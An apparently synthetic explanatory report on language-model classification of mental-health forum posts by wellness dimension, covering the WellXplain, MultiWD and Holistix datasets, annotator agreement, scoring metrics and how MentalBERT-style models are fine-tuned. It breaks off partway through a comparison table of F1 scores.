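# Language models that detect wellbeing dimensions in social-media posts, and their reliability for mental-health screening

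## Wellness dimensions, screening and the measures used to score a classifier

Wellness-dimension classification means identifying which part of a writer's life a short mental-health forum post shows to be in trouble: body, studies, work, relationships, feelings or sense of purpose. One Reddit user wrote "I've almost failed 3 classes the past 3 school years" and added that another failure was close. *WELLXPLAIN* (Garg, 2023) labels this fragment "intellectual and vocational aspect" and gives the words about the failed classes as the reason. Three postgraduate students labelled 3,092 such posts and marked the reasons, and a clinical psychologist checked the labels. Researchers then train a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text, to label new posts in the same way. The trained model is called a classifier.

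Garg's collection, WellXplain, is one of three public datasets of this kind. The second, MultiWD, allows a post to have several labels. The third, described in *Holistix* (Shakeel, Ahmad and Saxena, 2025), contains 1,420 posts from the forums of Beyond Blue, an Australian mental-health organisation.

### Where the six dimensions come from

The wellness labels go back to Halbert Dunn, a biostatistician and public-health physician who in 1959 urged colleagues to aim at more than the absence of disease, a goal Dunn called high-level wellness. Dunn defined it as a way of functioning that makes the most of what a person is capable of, in the surroundings where that person lives (quoted in Prescott, Logan and Katz, 2019, *Preventive Medicine for Person, Place, and Planet*). Dunn set no optimum level, describing wellness as "a direction in progress toward an ever-higher potential of functioning",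 and held that a nation could have it as well as a person.

Dunn wrote of body, mind and spirit. Bill Hettler, a physician and co-founder of the National Wellness Institute, later divided wellness into six dimensions. *The Six Dimensions of Wellness* (Hettler, 1976) offered the model as advice on how to live, with maxims for each dimension. One is that it is better to be physically fit than out of shape.

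Garg credits Dunn with the definitions in WellXplain, but their wording closely follows Hettler's, down to the warning against tobacco, drugs and excessive alcohol. Garg also presents Dunn's wellness as a state of complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, which is how the World Health Organization (WHO) defined health in 1946. Dunn was trying to get away from the idea of health as a fixed state. Shakeel and colleagues credit both Dunn and Hettler. The mix-up doesn't change any labels, but it weakens Garg's argument that Dunn's established theory makes them credible, because the students worked from a health-promotion model and rules written by the project's own experts.

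Those extra rules were necessary because Hettler describes lives that are going well, while forum posts mostly describe problems. The table compares what Hettler meant by each dimension with the complaints that Shakeel and colleagues told their annotators (the people who label the posts) to look for.

| Dimension | Hettler's meaning, in short | Complaints that point to it in Holistix |
|---|---|---|
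| Physical | Regular activity, a sound diet, and knowing when to seek medical care | Tiredness, poor sleep, illness, medication, dislike of one's body |
| Intellectual | Creative and stimulating mental activity that widens knowledge and skills | Academic stress, feeling not clever enough, frustration with learning |
| Vocational (Hettler's "occupational") | Satisfaction and enrichment through work | Unhappiness at work, a stalled career, money trouble tied to work |
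| Social | Contributing to one's community and living in harmony with others | Loneliness, strained relationships, breakups, bullying |
| Spiritual | A search for meaning and purpose, and acting in line with one's values | Hopelessness, self-doubt, no sense of purpose |
| Emotional | Awareness and acceptance of one's feelings, and the capacity to manage them | Instability, exhaustion, extreme sadness, not coping |

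The right-hand column is not simply the opposite of the middle one. Much of Hettler's social dimension concerns improving the community and preserving nature, which few people in distress post about. Hettler also considers doubt and despair important experiences in a spiritual search, whereas in Holistix hopelessness and self-doubt are signs of spiritual trouble.

The boundaries between dimensions also vary. Hettler places classroom learning under the intellectual dimension, as do Shakeel and colleagues. But the Wellness Alliance's *Six Dimensions of Wellness*, a 2026 summary from a membership organisation that still uses the model, defines occupational wellness as enrichment through "professional, academic, or volunteer work". Under that definition, the failed classes mentioned at the start of this section would count as occupational. WellXplain avoids this problem by merging the intellectual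 and vocational dimensions into one label. It also merges the spiritual and emotional dimensions, which leaves four labels.

### Which area of life, and how well

A label in these datasets records which area of life a post complains about, not how well the writer is. For example, two of Garg's sample posts are labelled "social aspect". In one, the writer mentions a bad family and a recent breakup and has always been "bad at making friends". In the other, the writer is 21, has lost both parents, and has been thrown out and cut off by a brother. The labelling does not distinguish between these posts, and WellXplain has no label for a writer who is doing fine.

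Psychologists measure a person's level of wellbeing with questionnaires. Ryff (1989), in *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?*, asked adults to rate themselves on six scales: self-acceptance, warm relationships, independence, managing one's surroundings, a sense of purpose, and personal growth. A higher score means greater wellbeing. Hettler's model also has six dimensions, but they only partly overlap with Ryff's. *The PERMA-Profiler* has 23 items and scores the five parts of wellbeing proposed by the psychologist Martin Seligman: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

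Some researchers do ask language models to estimate the level of someone's wellbeing, and the results suggest this is hard. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) used recordings of a minute or two from 111 people in Scotland, who described a typical day under the COVID-19 lockdown. The participants also filled in Ryff's questionnaire. Twelve language models read the transcripts and estimated each person's score. The best model's estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the true scores. (A correlation of 1 would mean that estimates and scores rise together in a perfect line, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) Squaring 0.44 gives about 0.2, so the estimates account for roughly a fifth of the variation between people. The same model also underestimated people's scores, with an average of 78 points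 against a true average of 92.

Loweimi and colleagues also recalculated the rank correlation for that model using only the best-predicted three quarters of the recordings. It rose from 0.41 to 0.8, which they take as a sign of what the models can do given enough information. But they chose the recordings by the size of the model's error, not by how much the person had said. Discarding the worst errors would raise almost any correlation, and someone using such a tool could not do it without already knowing the true scores.

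### Screening and diagnosis

The papers on wellness dimensions often use the word "screening", which has a fairly strict meaning in medicine. *Chapter 9 Screening*, from a primer by the Association of Faculties of Medicine of Canada (AFMC), distinguishes screening from diagnosis by who is tested. Screening is for people who have no symptoms and seem to be at average risk, while diagnosis is for people whose symptoms or signs already point to a higher risk. The same test could be used for either. People whom screening finds to be at higher risk need further investigation to establish whether they have the disease. Screening is based on the assumption that a disease found earlier responds better to treatment, which is not always true. WHO's *When is screening for cancer the right course of action* (2022) warns that there will always be false positives (healthy people whom the test flags) and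 false negatives (ill people whom it misses).

The case for screening forum posts starts with the shortage of mental-health care. Garg cites reports from August 2021 that 1.6 million people in England were on waiting lists for it. Shakeel and colleagues estimate that about 280 million people worldwide have depression, and list stigma and too few professionals among the reasons many don't get timely help. Garg notes that people who keep their troubles from a professional may still describe them online, where they can be anonymous. At the time of writing, Reddit's depression forum had 934,000 subscribers and its forum for suicidal people had 401,000. A program that read such posts could alert a moderator or point the writer to a suitable service.

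Garg argues for sorting posts by wellness dimension, rather than only flagging distress, because a cry for help may otherwise get a generic reply. Someone who has lost a job and someone who has lost a child need different things, and a label such as "vocational" or "social" would be a start towards telling them apart.

Medical screening is meant for apparently healthy people, so classifying these posts by wellness dimension is not screening in that sense. Shakeel and colleagues drew their posts from Beyond Blue's boards on anxiety, depression, trauma, grief, and suicidal thoughts and self-harm, among others, where people have mostly noticed already that something is wrong. A classifier that must assign every post to one of four or six troubled areas also cannot pick out the people who need help. Somebody, or another program, must first decide which posts deserve attention. Garg's team did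 this by hand, keeping only posts about experiences that bear on mental disturbance. After that step, a dimension label could still be useful for choosing what kind of help to offer.

### Scoring a classifier

Researchers score a classifier by holding back some of the labelled posts during training, then comparing its output on those posts with the annotators' labels. In an invented example, 100 posts are held back and the classifier decides only whether each one belongs to the vocational dimension.

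| Invented counts | Annotators: vocational | Annotators: another dimension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: vocational** | 16 (true positives, TP) | 8 (false positives, FP) | 24 |
| **Classifier: another dimension** | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 72 (true negatives, TN) | 76 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A table like this is called a confusion table. The classifier agrees with the annotators on 16 + 72 = 88 posts, so its accuracy is 88%. That figure is misleading because a program that never answered "vocational" would be 80% accurate while missing every vocational post.

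*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are true cases, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. *Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. Precision also depends on how common cases are in the group, so a figure from a dataset may not hold for a whole population. A "case" here is a post that annotators labelled vocational, so the recall of 0.80 does not measure how many people with depression the classifier would find.

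Precision and recall pull against each other. A classifier that flagged all 100 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of only 0.20. *F1* combines the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

For the classifier that flags everything, the ordinary average of precision and recall is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33. F1 does not depend on true negatives, so it would still be 0.73 if the table had 720 of them instead of 72.

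With four or six dimensions, researchers make such a table for each one, treating that dimension as the case and the others as non-cases. They can then report an F1 for each dimension or average them. A plain average (macro-F1) counts a rare dimension as much as a common one, while a weighted average counts dimensions with more posts more heavily. The two averages can differ noticeably when a classifier does badly on a rare dimension.

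The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four cells. It is the Pearson correlation from the speech study, applied to two columns of yes-or-no answers, and it runs from −1 through 0, which is no better than chance, to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

= (16 × 72 − 8 × 4) / √(24 × 20 × 80 × 76) = 1,120 / 1,708 = 0.66

*Kappa* starts from the observed agreement, 88 posts in 100, and takes off what luck alone would produce. If the classifier said "vocational" for a random 24% of posts and the annotators for a random 20%, both would say it for 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of posts. Both would say "another dimension" for 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.6%, and kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the classifier covers:

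kappa = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65

Kappa is the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct, so researchers also use it to measure agreement between annotators before any agreed answer exists. For WellXplain's four labels, Garg reports a kappa of 0.74 among the three students, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Given how often each label appears in the dataset, two students would agree by chance about 27% of the time, so a kappa of 0.74 means that any two gave a post the same label roughly 81% of the time.

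## How posts are collected and labelled

The posts in all three datasets come from forums where people write about depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Researchers downloaded the posts, discarded the ones they couldn't use, and had students label the rest. Every later experiment uses those labels as the correct answers, so mistakes at this stage affect the scores.

### From forum to dataset

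For WellXplain, Garg used a Python tool to collect Reddit posts, keeping only each post's title and text and leaving out the author and date to protect privacy. The posts came from r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, according to Liyanage, Garg and colleagues (2023) in *Augmenting Reddit Posts to Determine Wellness Dimensions impacting Mental Health*. Reddit allows posts of up to 40,000 characters, but Garg set a limit of 256 words because long posts take more resources to process. After the team cleaned the data by hand, 3,092 items remained, where an item is one row of the dataset, containing a piece of text and its label.

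MultiWD draws on the same two forums. In *Data Science in Mental Health*, Sathvik, who built the dataset with Garg, recalls that the team gathered thousands of posts over two months and kept about 3,200. Garg, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the exact figure as 3,281 in *MULTIWD*. According to the download page, Garg's *MultiWD*, the input is text and the output is six yes-or-no labels, one for each wellness dimension.

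Shakeel and colleagues started the Holistix dataset with 2,000 posts from seven Beyond Blue discussion boards. They removed empty, duplicate, irrelevant, off-topic and very long posts, leaving 1,420. They kept each post's text and board name, but no information about the writer. They describe the dataset as specific to the Australian population, which is a reasonable guess given the forum, but they couldn't check this for each post.

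This filtering makes the datasets tidier than the forums. It removed nearly three in ten of the downloaded Beyond Blue posts, and a program running on the live forum would have to handle such posts too.

### How much text an item holds

The papers call their items "posts", but the items are shorter than that word suggests. WellXplain has 72,813 words and 3,376 sentences in 3,092 items, or about 24 words and 1.1 sentences each. Holistix has 37,082 words and 2,271 sentences in 1,420 items, or about 26 words and 1.6 sentences each.

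*WellDunn* (2024), by Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues, tested language models on WellXplain and MultiWD. It gives very different average lengths, 112 words for WellXplain and 632 for MultiWD. Neither can be right, because an average of 112 words would bring WellXplain to about 346,000 words, nearly five times Garg's total, and Sathvik puts the longest MultiWD post at 300 words.

The most likely explanation is that Mohammadi and colleagues counted characters rather than words. The WellXplain item about failed classes, quoted at the start of this report, has 19 words and 97 characters, or about five characters a word. At that rate, 112 characters is about 22 words, close to the true average, and 632 characters is about 130 words. Their figure of 25 for the average WellXplain explanation is probably also in characters, since Garg's explanation spans average between 3.5 and 5.5 words, depending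 on the dimension.

| | WellXplain | MultiWD | Holistix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | r/depression, r/SuicideWatch | r/depression, r/SuicideWatch | Beyond Blue boards |
| Items | 3,092 | 3,281 | 1,420 |
| Labels | One of four | Yes or no for each of six | One of six |
| Average length | 24 words | Probably about 130 words | 26 words |
| Longest item | 231 words | 300 words | 115 words |

Distressed people's Reddit posts are usually longer than one sentence, but the datasets WellXplain and MultiWD contain pieces of posts. Mohammadi and colleagues explain in their ethics statement that the posts were cut into sentences and short paragraphs, which were labelled independently and shuffled to make the writers harder to identify. The text was also rephrased. The average text lengths fit this account, with WellXplain made mostly of sentences and MultiWD of short paragraphs.

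Cutting the posts protects privacy, but an annotator who sees one sentence can't use the rest of the post to interpret it. Some items don't show what kind of forum they came from. Mohammadi and colleagues counted the items that name depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or suicide. In WellXplain the counts add up to 322, so at most about one item in ten names any of them. In MultiWD, which has longer items, at least 519 (16%) name depression.

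Nobody outside the project knows how many people wrote the 3,092 items. Several items could come from one post, and a random split may then put some of them in the training data and others in the test data, which can inflate scores.

### What the labels add up to

| Dimension | WellXplain | Holistix |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 740 (24%) | 296 (21%) |
| Intellectual | 592 (19%), merged with vocational | 155 (11%) |
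| Vocational | (counted above) | 150 (11%) |
| Social | 1,139 (37%) | 406 (29%) |
| Spiritual | 621 (20%), merged with emotional | 190 (13%) |
| Emotional | (counted above) | 223 (16%) |

The WellXplain column uses the counts from Liyanage and colleagues. Garg's preprint lists 750 physical items instead of 740, which would make the total 3,102 rather than the dataset's actual 3,092. Garg's percentages for the four classes add up to 100.3% for the same reason.

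For MultiWD, Sathvik reports only that the social, emotional and physical labels are the most common and that the spiritual and vocational ones are rare. Mohammadi and colleagues count the labels only in posts that name depression: 519 have the social label, 425 the emotional, 292 the physical, 159 the intellectual, 148 the vocational and 40 the spiritual. Emotional labels outnumber spiritual ones by more than ten to one in these posts, whereas in Holistix the two are nearly equal in number. Some of this difference may come from who writes on each forum, but it is large enough to suggest that the two teams separated "spiritual" from "emotional" differently.

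The class counts can't show which problems are most common in society, because people choose a forum to suit their problem. Garg nevertheless infers from the many social items that people struggle most with loneliness and with those close to them, and from the few intellectual and vocational items that there is "strong administrative control and good governance" in that area. Shakeel and colleagues draw much the same conclusions about Australia, but three of the seven boards they used are about relationships and family, supporting friends and family, and grief, so a large social class was close to guaranteed. The ranking also depends on how the researchers divide the dimensions. Merging the spiritual and emotional items in Holistix, as Garg did in WellXplain, gives a class of 413 items, which is larger than the social class of 406.

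### Training the annotators and measuring agreement

Garg's experts were a senior clinical psychologist, a rehabilitation counsellor and a researcher who works on the computer analysis of social-media language. They first tried out the six dimensions on 40 items and found it hard to separate intellectual from vocational, and emotional from social. They then merged intellectual with vocational, but they merged emotional with spiritual and kept social separate. The pilot as described therefore explains only the first merger, though "social" may be a slip for "spiritual" in the account of it. Garg also cites Dunn's model in support of the four classes.

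The three students then trained in three sessions, labelling 40 samples in each. Afterwards they labelled every item independently, and each item was given the majority label. Garg does not report how many of these labels the psychologist's check changed.

Their kappa of 0.74 means that any two students disagreed on about 19% of the items, so between about 580 and 870 items did not get a unanimous label. The higher figure, about 28% of the items, applies if every dispute was a two-against-one split, because then only two of the three possible pairs disagree. The lower figure, 19%, applies if all three students chose different labels in every dispute. The dataset has columns for the text, the explanation and the final class, so users can't tell which items were disputed.

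Two students independently labelled the Holistix posts and reached a kappa of 0.76. With six classes of these sizes, they would agree by chance about 19% of the time, so their kappa implies that they agreed on about 80% of posts. That is no better than in WellXplain. The kappa is slightly higher because chance agreement is less likely with six classes than with four.

Two annotators can't produce a majority when they disagree, and if both labelled all 1,420 posts, they disagreed on roughly 275. The guidelines call for a second annotator to check 20% of the entries and for the team to discuss 10% of the ambiguous cases. Shakeel and colleagues don't explain how they settled the rest.

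MultiWD's labelling criteria came from a panel of experts in the same three professions as WellXplain's panel, and students were trained to apply the criteria. Sathvik reports no kappa for the students, and neither the journal abstract nor the download page gives one.

Kappa values around 0.75 are good for this kind of material. *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts* describes posts from ReachOut, another Australian support forum, which three judges sorted by how urgently a moderator should respond. The judges discussed about 200 posts together and drew up a flowchart before labelling the rest separately. Their kappa was 0.71, even after leaving out 22 posts that at least one judge had found ambiguous.

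Agreement shows that annotators apply the rules in the same way, but not that the rules are good. It is also less informative when annotators check someone else's answers. In WellXplain, the three students chose the explanation spans together, and the experts then marked each one "agree" or "disagree". The experts' kappa of 0.87 measures how similarly they judged the students' spans, not whether they would have chosen the same words themselves.

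There is a similar doubt about PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 Reddit posts labelled for the nine symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024) notes that PRIMATE's makers reported a kappa of 0.67, which rose to 0.85 once mental-health professionals became involved. They gave no other measure of label quality and did not explain what the professionals did. The kappa could have risen because the annotators' judgement improved or because they accepted the same corrections.

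### Rules for hard cases

Garg wrote "perplexity guidelines", as did Shakeel and colleagues. The guidelines are rules for posts that perplex annotators, and are unrelated to the perplexity score used to test language models. Annotators need the rules because a text often touches several dimensions and they have to pick one.

Some posts are easy to label because the writer says what matters most. In one of Garg's examples, a person mentions an ex and stress at work, then says that nothing compares to the loss of a baby. Garg labels the post social, and most readers would probably agree that the loss is its main subject.

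In a harder example, a student who has just been suspended from school writes that family and friends have all lost trust in them, that they are not cut out for anything, and "I don't think the world has a place for me". When a post describes several troubles, the rule is to find the words that point to the more focused consequence for the person's health. Garg reasons that the suspension affects the intellectual and vocational dimension, and that this in turn disturbs the writer's relationships, so the label is social.

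But the student goes from the suspension to lost trust, and then to feeling that there is no place for them in the world. That feeling sounds spiritual or emotional. Another of Garg's examples, which starts with failing half of one's classes and ends with no motivation and no will to live, has the label "spiritual and emotional".

In a third example, the writer finds that "being bored 9-5 is even more depressing" and describes persistent anxiety that no amount of effort relieves. Garg labels the post intellectual and vocational, because "9-5" clearly means working hours. This label names the cause, whereas the suspended student's label names an effect. An annotator could defend each of these labels, but it's hard to state one rule that produces all of them.

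Shakeel and colleagues discuss a much shorter case, "I feel lost". One annotator may read it as a search for meaning and label it spiritual, while another may read it as confusion or distress and label it emotional. Feeling lost could fit their list of signs for either dimension. For unclear phrases, they advise looking at the surrounding sentences. For example, "I feel overwhelmed" is labelled vocational if the previous sentence mentions three deadlines from a boss. But items average only 1.6 sentences, so there is often no previous sentence to check.

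The same phrase would cause no disagreement in WellXplain, because both readings lead to the merged class, and in MultiWD it could have both labels. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the design of the labels rather than from careless students.

The list of signs is inconsistent about belonging. It puts a lack of belonging under the social dimension, but its sample sentence for the emotional dimension is about hating oneself and not belonging in this world. Shakeel and colleagues admit that annotators may label "I don't belong anywhere" as either social or emotional.

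### What a single label discards

In both single-label datasets, annotators can see several troubles in an item but record only one. Under the Holistix guidelines, they note every dimension that fits, then choose the dominant one. One example in the guidelines is "My volunteer work helps me connect with others, but I'm exhausted," which has vocational as its dominant label and social and physical as secondary labels. The writer is positive about the volunteering and the social connections and complains only of exhaustion, which a final label of "vocational" would hide.

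A label can also leave out a more serious problem. Garg labels the line "maybe I'll drink myself to death before I wind up homeless" as intellectual and vocational, because homelessness is a financial risk, and treats the drinking as a metaphor. That may be right, but a moderator who saw only the label might send this person advice about money.

A dataset that allows several labels per post shows roughly how much information is lost when only one is allowed. *Extracting Multiple Worries From Breast Cancer Patient Blogs Using Multilabel Classification* describes 2,272 posts, each with yes-or-no labels for five kinds of worry: treatment, physical, psychological, work or money, and family or friends. Of these posts, 39.3% had exactly one label, 36.8% had two or more, and 23.9% had none. If the annotators had been required to give each post exactly one label, they would have had to drop 1,155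 of the 2,883 labels (40%) and assign a worry to 544 posts that had none.

Blog posts are likely to be longer than the sentences in WellXplain, so the loss there is probably smaller. Cutting posts up puts a writer's troubles in separate items, with no link between them. Holistix sometimes does this on purpose. Its guidelines split a sentence about journalling to manage stress and eating badly into an emotional entry and a physical one.

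Labelling is still difficult when annotators can give a post several labels. Annotators of the cancer blogs agreed on all five labels for only 40% of posts. Their kappa was lowest for "psychological" worries, at 0.56, compared with 0.76 for physical ones. Feelings seem to be the hardest to label here too, as Shakeel and colleagues found with the emotional and spiritual dimensions.

### Missing: people who are not in distress

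Garg criticises earlier research for studying only posts that already show signs of mental trouble, such as those from forums on depression and suicide. The same criticism applies to WellXplain, MultiWD and Holistix. None of them includes a comparison group of people who are not in distress, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a classifier would flag someone who is well.

Because WellXplain and Holistix have no "none" class, a classifier trained on either would label every post, even a recipe, as showing trouble in some dimension. MultiWD allows a post to be labelled "no" on all six dimensions, which would mean it shows no trouble in any area, but that post would still come from r/depression or r/SuicideWatch.

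Not every post on such forums expresses distress. *Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression* (2022) also used posts from mental-health subreddits, but its two expert annotators could label a post "not depressed", "moderate" or "severe". Under their rules, "not depressed" covers posts that reflect a passing feeling, ask about medication or seek help for a friend. Shakeel and colleagues took posts from the "Supporting Friends and Family" board. Someone writing there about a brother's depression may be coping well, but if the post passed the filtering, the annotators had to choose which part of life it showed to be troubled.

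In the ReachOut data, judges marked 931 of 1,588 posts (58.6%) "green", the least urgent of four levels, and only 82 (5.2%) "crisis". A green label doesn't mean that the writer was well, but a system that could not distinguish green posts from the rest would waste much of a moderator's time.

Many mental-health datasets have a comparison group. Garg's survey of earlier work lists a Reddit collection with 9,210 users in its depression group and 107,274 in its control group. The newer *CNSocialDepress* (2025), built from the Chinese platform Weibo, covers 116 people who posted that they had been diagnosed with depression and 117 who showed no sign of it, each with at least 60 posts. Four senior researchers with expertise in psychology labelled individual passages, so one post can contain several kinds of evidence, such as a symptom and a possible cause. The dataset keeps each person's posts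 together and preserves much of the information that WellXplain and Holistix discard. After this labelling, some people's overall status differed from their status in the dataset they were selected from.

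## How MentalBERT, PsychBERT and GPT models are trained on the labels

Researchers use a labelled dataset to adjust an existing language model. They rarely train one from scratch, because a few thousand short texts are far too little to learn English from. Most models in the wellness studies are versions of BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed at Google. BERT is an encoder model, which turns a whole text into numbers that a classifier uses to predict a label. MentalBERT and PsychBERT have the same design and differ from BERT mainly in the extra text they were trained on.

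### From a post to a label

Garg illustrates the task with a post that begins "Lately, I've been feeling a bit isolated from everyone", whose writer adds that loneliness is setting in. The example uses GPT-3 and hypothetical probabilities, but it can also show how BERT works because the last steps are the same for an encoder.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a drug name would probably be split into several pieces. This post comes to about 20 tokens. BERT adds a special marker at the start, which is used for classification. It then gives each token a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, that depends on the token and its position in the text.

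These vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer recalculates every token's vector as a mixture of all the vectors in the post, using weights that it works out for each pair of tokens. This is the attention mechanism:

weight of token j for token i = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √64)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of 64 numbers that the layer calculates from the vectors of the two tokens. Multiplying them number by number and adding up the results gives a high score when they match well. Softmax turns a list of scores z₁ to zₖ into positive shares that add up to 1:

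softmax(zᵢ) = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₖ)

Each layer does this 12 times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head calculates q and k in its own way. Garg imagines one head giving high weights to "feeling" and "loneliness" and another to "isolated from everyone". Nobody assigns these roles, because training determines what each head does.

Mixing the vectors matters because the same word can point to different dimensions. Garg notes that "feeling lonely" belongs to the social class and "feeling useless" to the spiritual and emotional one. A "soul sucking job" is vocational, but being unable to connect with one's soul is spiritual. A program that only counted words would treat "feeling" the same way in both of its phrases, and "soul" the same way in both of its own. BERT gives "soul" a different vector in each phrase because the vector includes information from the surrounding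 words.

The last layer's vector for the marker at the front serves as a summary of the post. A classification layer multiplies this vector by a grid of weights, with one row of 768 weights per label, to produce a score for each label. For WellXplain's four labels, this adds 3,072 weights to BERT's 110 million. *MentalBERT* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly larger classifier that also applies a curved function, the hyperbolic tangent.

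Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 0.47, 0.00, 2.71 and 0.88 give the probabilities in Garg's illustration: 0.08 for physical, 0.05 for intellectual and vocational, 0.75 for social, and 0.12 for spiritual and emotional. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, which is "social" for this post.

### How the labels change the model

In training, the program compares these probabilities with the annotators' label and calculates a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction. Garg uses categorical cross-entropy:

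loss = −(y₁ ln p₁ + y₂ ln p₂ + y₃ ln p₃ + y₄ ln p₄)

Each p is a predicted probability, and each y is 1 for the annotators' label and 0 for the others, so the loss depends only on the probability of the annotators' label. If they labelled the post "social", the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If they labelled it "spiritual and emotional", which could be reasonable for a post about feelings, the loss is −ln 0.12, or about 2.12. A classifier that gave each label a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39 on every post.

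The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the four scores is p − y. With "social" as the label, the slopes are 0.08, 0.05, −0.25 and 0.12, so the update raises the social score and lowers the other three. Similar corrections pass back through all 12 layers, so this process, called fine-tuning, changes all of BERT's weights as well as the new ones. Devlin and colleagues note that the marker's vector isn't a meaningful summary of a text before fine-tuning.

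The loss is calculated as if the annotators' label were certain, even where the students disagreed. If two students chose "social" for this post and the third chose "spiritual and emotional", the majority label would give a loss of 0.29, and further training would push the social probability towards 1. If the y values were instead the students' votes, 2/3 and 1/3, the loss would be 0.90, and it would be lowest when the probabilities matched the votes. Training on WellXplain in this way would require the students' individual votes.

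### When a post can have several labels

Softmax suits WellXplain and Holistix, where the probabilities compete for a total of 1. MultiWD has six yes-or-no labels per post, so a classifier needs six separate probabilities. The usual choice is the sigmoid function, which converts each score on its own:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The loss is then binary cross-entropy, which adds up six terms:

loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

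Suppose that annotators marked the same post as both social and emotional, and that the classifier gave these invented probabilities:

| Dimension | Annotators | Probability of "yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | No | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Intellectual | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vocational | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Social | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Spiritual | No | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Emotional | Yes | 0.70 | 0.36 |

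The probabilities add up to 2, and the total loss is 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would give the post both correct labels.

Mohammadi and colleagues trained models on both WellXplain and MultiWD with a loss they abbreviate to SCE, which they expand in different places as "sigmoid cross-entropy", "softmax cross entropy" and "stochastic cross-entropy". Sigmoid would fit MultiWD and softmax would fit WellXplain, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they used a different loss for each dataset. They also trained versions with Gambler's Loss, which allows a model to withhold an answer.

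### Pretraining on hidden words

Fine-tuning on so few posts works because BERT has already gone through a much longer training stage, called pretraining, which needs no annotators. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, chose 15% of the tokens at random, and trained BERT to predict them from the text on both sides. For example, in "I have always been bad at making ___", BERT has to give "friends" a high probability. The loss is again cross-entropy, now with 30,000 possible answers instead of four.

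A mask symbol replaces the token in 80% of the chosen places, a random token replaces it in 10%, and the original stays in the other 10%. Without this variation, BERT would train only on texts with mask symbols, which real posts don't contain. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage follows another in the original document.

Ji and colleagues continued this pretraining with text about mental health. They started from BERT's finished weights, which saved computing time and kept what the model had learned from general English. Their corpus was 13,671,785 sentences from seven Reddit forums. If those sentences average about 22 words, as WellXplain's do, the corpus has about 300 million words, a little under a tenth of BERT's original training text. Training ran for 624,000 updates and took about eight days on four graphics processors. With 64 texts per update, that is nearly three passes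 through the corpus, assuming one sentence per text. They did the same with RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's basic design but a different pretraining method, and called the result MentalRoBERTa.

In *PsychBERT*, Vajre, Naylor and colleagues also started from BERT and trained it further on about 40,000 research papers on psychology, psychiatry and related fields, and roughly 200,000 social-media conversations about mental health. Their description of the released model doesn't name the platforms.

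Neither model learned the wellness dimensions at this stage. Garg attributes MentalBERT's good results to training on "mental and wellness-oriented datasets", but the Reddit corpus has no wellness labels. *CASE* (2024) argues more generally that Reddit posts and research abstracts may not teach a model psychology. That matters less when a model has to recognise that "9-5" refers to a job than when it has to decide whether "I feel lost" is spiritual or emotional. Predicting hidden words teaches a model which words occur together on these forums, but the rule for telling the two dimensions apart has to come from the annotators.

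### The same forums in pretraining and testing

Two of the seven forums in MentalBERT's pretraining corpus, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, are also the sources of WellXplain and MultiWD. *Domain-specific Continued Pretraining of Language Models for Capturing Long Context* (2023) reused that corpus to train models for longer posts, so their training data has the same overlap with the two datasets' sources.

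This could help MentalBERT in two ways. It has learned the slang and habits of these particular forums, though that might not carry over to another site. Its training data may also include some of the test posts, if users posted them before Ji and colleagues collected their corpus. WellXplain doesn't include dates, so nobody can check this from the published data. Even if MentalBERT did train on them, it would have seen the posts without their labels, and the WellXplain team's cutting and rephrasing would have made the test versions match the originals less closely. Overall, MentalBERT probably has a modest advantage over BERT that would shrink on a new forum.

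Ji and colleagues compared RoBERTa with their own model, MentalRoBERTa, on eight datasets, five of them from Reddit. The table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

| Task (dataset) | Source of the texts | RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (eRisk) | Reddit | 92.25 | 93.38 | +1.13 |
| Depression (Depression_Reddit) | Reddit | 95.11 | 94.23 | −0.88 |
| Suicide risk (UMD) | Reddit, mainly r/SuicideWatch | 60.26 | 58.58 | −1.68 |
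| Several disorders (SWMH) | Reddit | 72.03 | 72.16 | +0.13 |
| Stress (Dreaddit) | Reddit | 80.56 | 81.76 | +1.20 |
| Depression (CLPsych) | Twitter | 66.07 | 69.71 | +3.64 |
| Suicidal thoughts (T-SID) | Twitter | 88.76 | 89.01 | +0.25 |
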